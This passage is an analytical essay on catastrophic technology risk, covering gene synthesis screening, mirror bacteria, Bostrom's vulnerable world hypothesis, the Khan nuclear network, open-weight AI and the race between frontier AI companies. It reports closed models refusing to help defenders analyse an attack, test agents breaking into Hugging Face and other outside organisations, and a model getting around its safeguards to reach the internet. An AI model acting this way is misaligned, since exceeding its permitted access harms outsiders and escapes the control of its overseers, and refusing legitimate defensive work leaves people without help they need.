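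Congress could extend screening to orders from private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers, including foreign suppliers, to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that suppliers worldwide could decide to screen for the sake of access to the American market, without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but not for small firms that sell only in their home countries.

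Even universal screening of DNA orders would mostly stop people who have no good reason to want dangerous DNA. Evans was a respected virologist working at a university with his employer's knowledge, so a supplier checking his identity would have found nothing wrong. Someone other than the supplier has to decide whether an established scientist's reason is good enough.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse. Nobody can yet make a mirror cell, but chemists can make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

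In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They feared that immune systems would largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which might then infect people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble attacking them too, so an escape could cause lasting damage around the world. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers not create them unless strong new evidence showed that they were safe, and that funders not pay for the attempt.

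Some who signed the warning had been interested in making mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. The warning is more credible because these signatories understood the science and had something to lose.

Other scientists thought the alarm premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, who leads one of the main groups making mirror molecules, defended that work and warned against stopping useful research because of a distant danger. Some critics also doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough food in a world of ordinary molecules, though the scientists who issued the warning think some could.

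These critics disagree mainly about how early to stop work towards a mirror bacterium, and few argue that anyone should make one. A ban on all mirror molecules would lose possible medicines and prevent very little harm by itself. A ban on only the finished organism might come too late, because the last step could be easy once all the parts existed. A sensible limit would fall between the two, but choosing it requires predicting how hard the remaining steps will be, and the people best able to predict this are also those a strict limit would hurt most.

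In February 2025, some participants at a California meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar issued a statement against creating mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 went further by including the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, although it generally does not restrict purely computational work.

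Restraint on mirror organisms is easier now than it is likely to be later, because no laboratory is close to creating one, no company sells a product that depends on them, and there is no rival programme to fear. However, the scientists who have given up the goal were probably among the most worried, so those who continue related work may be less cautious on average. The American ban also excludes privately funded research and most foreign research, as it does for other dangerous organisms. Legislators could close that gap for mirror organisms today without shutting down any existing business.

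## What changes as dangerous technology becomes cheaper

In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus, whose genome is about 7,500 letters long, from synthetic DNA. About fifteen years later, David Evans's team assembled the horsepox genome, which is nearly thirty times as long. By Evans's account, the work took about six months and cost about $100,000. As a technology matures, suppliers take over the difficult steps, and newcomers can avoid old mistakes by reading published papers. More people can then act alone, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse and can defeat safeguards that used to work.

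Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a thousand would use a certain weapon if they could get it, and that vetting stops 90% of those people. If five people pass the vetting, the chance that at least one of them would use the weapon is about 1 in 2,000. If 5,000 people pass, the chance is about 39%, and the vetting would have to stop 99.99% of dangerous applicants to bring it back to 1 in 2,000. Five governments can also negotiate and threaten to retaliate against one another, which is hardly possible among 5,000 strangers, some of whom may not mind dying.

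### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

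- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

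Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", begins with a real event from 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium.

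If nuclear weapons could be made from materials as common as glass and batteries, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. The American government might have shut down university physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries after the first cities were destroyed, using paid informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The world avoided this because physics happens to make nuclear weapons hard to build.

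Easy nukes are an example of one of his four types of vulnerability, which correspond roughly to the four causes of unilateral risk:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes" | Spread |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have a strong incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": nuclear rivals who can each destroy the other's weapons by attacking first | Competition |
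| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": a climate so sensitive that emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Cost-shifting |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Misjudgement |

A weapon that takes a small group a year to make can still create a Type 1 vulnerability if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom thinks a group would probably succeed within a few years. Some groups have had the motive. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese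 cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

### What would count as evidence

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. No invention has devastated world civilisation yet, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Survivorship bias doesn't cancel that evidence, because most people could survive a catastrophe that met his definition. But if each major invention had a 1% chance of devastating civilisation, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of making its first 100 without such a catastrophe, and would have a 63% chance of at least one in the next 100.

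The best evidence for the hypothesis would be a cheap method of mass killing that used common materials and had no affordable defence. A way to enrich uranium in a small building would be a step towards that, so Bostrom would discourage research into laser enrichment. Evidence against the hypothesis would include signs that mass killing always requires something scarce, as nuclear weapons do, or that defences tend to get cheaper faster than weapons.

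The hypothesis is hard to refute because it gives no date, so even a century without a black ball would not disprove it. It seems more useful as a question to ask about particular technologies than as a forecast.

### Policing, world government and tyranny

Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual, for example, might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that a weapon that let an ordinary person kill a million people might about as easily let them kill a hundred million or everyone. The number of attackers civilisation could survive might therefore be anywhere from zero to thousands, so halving the number of attackers would matter only in a narrow range of cases.

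He therefore concentrates on two stronger remedies, much more preventive policing and effective global governance. To show how far policing could go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. When AI software detects suspicious behaviour in the recordings, it alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would mean an institution able to make every state give up a dangerous weapon and accept inspections. Some threats would require both remedies, because someone in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could start a worldwide pandemic.

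The obvious reply is that these powers could create a lasting tyranny. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He gives no overall verdict, but he offers several answers:

- Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Waiting for a threat to appear might be too late, since the warning could be as short as hours or days.
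- The system could require permission from several independent bodies before anyone used it.
- A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one during a crisis.
- Some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

The case for the last answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the system cut the chance of devastation over a century from 10% to 5%, it would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny by more than five percentage points. The danger of abuse begins as soon as governments build the system, while the protection is worth little unless a black ball appears.

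Even a very accurate system for identifying dangerous people would make many mistakes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", those who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. At one in a million, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that judged 99.9% of people correctly would catch all but eight of them, along with about 8 million innocent people. He suggests that after the loss of a few cities the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but here the ratio would be a thousand to one. Missing eight people would also be a disaster if any one of them could end civilisation.

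Without much better global governance, a panopticon could also make the largest state programmes harder to discover. The Soviet Union policed its citizens very closely, which did not restrain the government's own biological weapons programme and helped to hide it. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, for example, the KGB confiscated hospital records. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance might worsen dangers that come from states.

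Bostrom also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as vetting the staff of certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers, which would be stricter than today's screening of orders. For now, these seem better than broader measures because, although they would miss some technologies that could destroy civilisation, they would give nobody the means to control a whole population.

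### Whether technology can be steered

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković mainly objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify the dangerous ones (Bostrom's "black balls") and avoid developing them. He compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who understands how the main groups of parts work together without needing to know every part in detail.

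The record in biology suggests that mapping dangerous technologies in advance would work some of the time. Scientists saw the danger of mirror bacteria early, but the first fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated, so a map would also mark some harmless technologies as dangerous. Publishing the map would also raise Szilard's problem, because it would show malicious people which technologies to pursue.

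Ćirković also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. He names the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If oppression produces people like her, mass surveillance could create more of the attackers it is meant to catch. His example is fictional, so it is not evidence for the effect, and Aum Shinrikyo emerged in democratic Japan. Still, Bostrom does not consider this possible drawback, which would be greatest under the most intrusive policing.

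In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the wider school of thought that grew out of Bostrom's early work for an apparent commitment to technological determinism, roughly the belief that technologies will arrive whatever people decide. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that a proposed remedy does more harm than good. They want a much broader range of people to help decide which risks are worth taking.

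The charge of determinism is only partly fair to Bostrom. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and points out that the order in which they arrive matters even if all of them eventually do. He objects to relying on this permanently, because a delay does not help if no defence ever becomes available. History gives some support to both sides. Sweden dropped its bomb research and some biologists gave up trying to make mirror life, but in both cases few people were involved and they could do without the technology. Steering a technology is likely to be much harder once thousands of people can use it and many of them profit from it.

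### The A. Q. Khan network

Governments have tried harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than that of almost any other technology, yet one group of smugglers sold much of what a country needs to enrich uranium. Its leader, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Khan took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan, where he ran an enrichment programme for the country's bomb. He later used many of the same contacts to sell the technology abroad.

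| Customer | What the network supplied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 1987 | Centrifuge drawings and parts, and later a more advanced design | Iran announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium |
| North Korea, from the 1990s | About two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's then president | North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |
| Libya, from 1997 | Complete centrifuges, parts for many more, and plans for a bomb | Libya gave up the programme in 2003 without having enriched uranium |

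American and British intelligence agencies spent years watching the network, and the CIA recruited a Swiss engineer inside it, Urs Tinner. In October 2003 the authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to Italy and found thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya was already holding secret talks with Britain and the United States. That December it renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and it then gave inspectors details of what it had bought. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government never let foreign investigators question him. The government said he had acted without official approval, but many outside experts doubt this.

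Buying the technology did not quickly give any customer a working programme. Iran took 19 years to reach its announcement, and Libya left much of its equipment in boxes. A country still had to find uranium and train people to run cylinders that spin about a thousand times a second. Intelligence agencies could also follow and seize heavy equipment. Computer files were harder to track and seize. Swiss investigators found electronic bomb designs on computers belonging to Tinner's family, and although the Swiss government destroyed the copies it held, nobody could establish who else had them.

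### Open-weight AI

Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight AI model and run it, whereas A. Q. Khan's customers had to build machines from drawings. Any one of several developers can release such a model, even if the others think it unwise.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it used an index of many benchmarks to find the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test favours open models, because one can score slightly lower and still count as having caught up. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

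The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't release all their best models. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got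 about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Attempts are also getting cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Later that month, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

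The lag of several months between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for what closed models can already do, but it may be too short for organisations that are slow to update their systems. The lag may also change. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them after the same lag.

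### The case for open release

A developer can add safeguards to a closed model, ban a user or withdraw the model. The developer loses these options once people have copies of the weights, because they can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

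Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help analyse the attack because they misclassified the work as hacking, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used open models instead. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged governments not to ban open weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

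Researchers benefit too, since some safety work, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Users can run an open model privately and know that nobody will change or withdraw it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

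A delay would preserve many of these benefits. If a developer tests a model for an extra six months before releasing the weights, researchers get them six months later, whereas the harm from a mistaken release could continue indefinitely. Defenders could meanwhile use closed models with fewer safeguards, although the companies would then decide who qualifies for access as a defender.

Delay does less to address concentrated power, because the leading companies and governments would always have better models than everyone else. Bostrom's remedies carry a more severe form of this danger, because safety depends on trusting whoever is in charge. But open weights also disperse power less than they seem to, since an organisation with 100,000 AI chips can run far more copies of a model than a person with one chip.

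Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. AISI tested only cyber skills, on networks with no active defenders, so its results do not show that GLM-5.2 could cause civilisation-level harm. Banning all open models because of such results would sacrifice a lot to prevent limited damage. The case for withholding the weights would be far stronger if a model could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, because the developer could not undo the release once someone had downloaded them.

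## Frontier AI companies under competition

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The founders of several of them considered the technology dangerous, but argued that somebody would build it anyway and that it should be somebody careful.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman explaining in 2017 that he and his colleagues never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders.

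Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lawfare quotes the company as calling this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety among the leaders. Musk started xAI in 2023, saying he would rather have paused the technology but did not think a pause was realistic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and promised to keep safety ahead of capability.

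### Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk

Suppose an existing company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful newcomer has a 5% chance. If the newcomer replaces the existing company, the risk halves. But if both go ahead and their risks are independent, the total rises to 14.5%. The newcomer then makes the world safer only if its example brings the other company's risk down to about 5.3% or less. If competition instead pushes that company's risk up to 12%, the total is 16.4%. (All these numbers are invented.)

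So far, new companies have joined the competition without replacing earlier ones. Google kept developing AI after OpenAI was founded, as OpenAI did after Anthropic was. Each founder also expected to be more careful than the others, a belief that gives people a reason to hurry, as in Tan's "saviour premium". In Anthropic's defence, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have continued without it, but nobody can measure how much faster they have moved because of it.

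Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic reduces the overall risk by changing how its rivals behave, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

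Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place. That weakens the case for pushing ahead, though Amodei thinks a company that isn't leading has less effect on standards.

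There is some evidence for the race to the top. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But the story about recruits comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Rivals also have much less reason to copy a burdensome practice than an easy one. Publishing a risk report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, whereas matching a competitor's six-month delay means giving up a chance to overtake it.

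### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also weaken their safety standards when competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

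There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI relaxing its safeguards when a rival releases a model without them. If the rival's model will already help somebody plan an attack, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm than before. But every other developer could make the same argument, so the least careful release could end up setting the standard for all of them. The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse, because a second model that might escape its developer's control is a new source of danger, however many similar models already exist.

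In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, published in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

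This follows from the bet that Amodei and his colleagues made when they founded Anthropic. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, stopping alone would leave less careful people leading the field. But the same reasoning makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and Anthropic's new policy nearly makes that result a rule.

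Another kind of conditional promise is to slow down if everyone else does. Anthropic made one in June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That may prove right, but an offer to slow down together can be the start of an agreement, unlike a warning that a company will match a rival's worst behaviour.

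The older policies also dealt mainly with releasing finished models and paid too little attention to what happens during development, Altman said in September 2026 (*We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Free Press Journal). By then, several companies had learned that an unreleased model could harm outsiders. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any major training run it expects to make a model much more capable.

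### Harm from tests that outsiders never agreed to

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

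Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. The victim therefore had to respond to an attack whose source even OpenAI had not yet recognised. It also had to manage without the closed models that had refused to help. (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the incident as part of a joint project, but Hugging Face was the target of the attack and not a partner in the test.)

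Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations. The earliest case dated from April, at least three months before the public learned of it. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

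Google and Meta have also reported test models that did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* says that none of the four companies' incidents has had significant consequences so far. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal.

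These are still externalities. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests to learn about their own products, and other organisations lost time and security without having been asked. The companies responded mostly by changing their own work. OpenAI, for example, paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Such changes make another attack less likely, but they don't compensate the people who had to deal with the first one.

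Amodei worries more about a more capable group of agents behaving in the same way. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this guess, and he also wants the industry to slow down. If he is even roughly right, the damage would be at least ten times the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, which Trout puts at about $20 billion.

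### The employees' letter

On 28 July, while these incidents were coming to light, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back international work on technical means and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The statement says that the companies may soon automate this research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

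The Next Web reported that 1,134 AI insiders had initially signed a request to Washington for a way to slow AI, and Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. They included Amodei, Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), the chief scientist of Meta's AI group, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, endorses the letter and stresses that it does not ask anybody to slow down yet. Some signatories had doubts even about the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

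Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The letter suggests a slightly easier problem. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and that a company which holds back alone gets 0. What matters is the payoff from racing while the other holds back. If it is 5, racing is always better, even against a rival known to be restrained. If it is 3, a company does better by holding back as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. (Again, the payoffs are invented.)

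Better information could be enough to stop the race in the easier case, but in the harder one somebody would have to penalise the company that raced. The letter does not show which case is closer to the truth, because signing it required very little sacrifice and most signatories do not control their companies.

### Who slowed down in 2026

Companies also slowed parts of their work on their own, without waiting for the tools that the letter asked for. The main cases were:

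| Company and date | What it delayed | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of its Mythos model, for about four months | The model was too dangerous for the public | Closed much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was also on hold | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Meta pressed ahead |
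| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, with no fixed end date | A model had got around safeguards and reached the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | Google released the last of four Gemini 4 models on 18 November |
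| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, for 14 days | To give people time to study the model first | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

Pretraining is the first stage of training a large model. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well. Alignment means making a model act in line with human values and intentions.

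*OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS) reports the August pause, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the cause of the September pause. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives the dates of Google's releases.

Government orders also caused some delays. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company then took the model offline, three days after releasing it. Fortune (2026) reports that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. These orders may have been clumsy, but they held back both leading companies, whereas a company that delays by itself bears the disadvantage alone.

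Holding back a release does not necessarily slow development. Musk supported Amodei's call in September but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would keep it from criminals, but the company could still use it to build the next one. It would therefore do nothing about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human involvement.

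Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to address that problem. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety and security research. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would keep the newest one out of research on its successors about 15% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the newest model's improvement over it. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If new models still came every three months, a 60-day wait would keep the newest one out of that research about two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait nearly all of the time.

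In his November essay, Amodei also says that nothing had gone wrong to prompt the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work is not far enough along by January. The company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

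Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement of their own that day, "People must remain in control of the future". They want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says it will publish its progress on that measure.

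The statement sets no actual threshold and is more informative about the race itself. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a common limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

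### How much time a lead can buy

If a company is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its rival's speed, the rival draws level after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

A company cannot give up more progress than its lead without falling behind its rivals. With a three-month lead, it can stop completely for three months or work at half speed for six, and either way it gives up three months of progress.

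Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies slowed together, they would keep their order among themselves and could spend the larger lead:

| Who slows down | Lead over the nearest rival still at full speed | Longest complete stop | Longest period at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
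| One American company | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| All American companies, low estimate | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| All American companies, high estimate | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

By this reckoning, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, though the actual loss is probably smaller. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on the essay, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

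Some members of the group also have a smaller lead than others. If the best Chinese company is six months behind the American leader, an American company three months behind the leader is only three months ahead of the Chinese company. In a long joint slowdown, the Chinese company would overtake it first, so it would have the strongest reason to leave.

Even the larger lead may not be enough. Amodei hopes for an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. The American companies could gain a full year only by using up a 12-month lead, and nobody knows the size of the lead well enough to plan on that. In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might devote six months of its lead to safety. Six months would have been a quarter of that lead, but it is between half and all of the current one.

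This arithmetic assumes that followers keep going at full speed when the leaders slow down, but they may slow down too, because they learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Some train their models on the outputs of American models, and all can copy methods that have already succeeded. If the followers' speed halved when there was less to copy, a six-month lead would last through a 12-month stop.

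AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that an American slowdown would slow China. That seems right, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Followers could keep learning from existing American models for some time before they ran out of things to copy. The effect on the American lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk predicts that limits on computing power would shrink the lead, whereas holding back releases might preserve it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

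### Whether the pauses mean anything

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's pause happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Outsiders cannot verify the 14-day wait either, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

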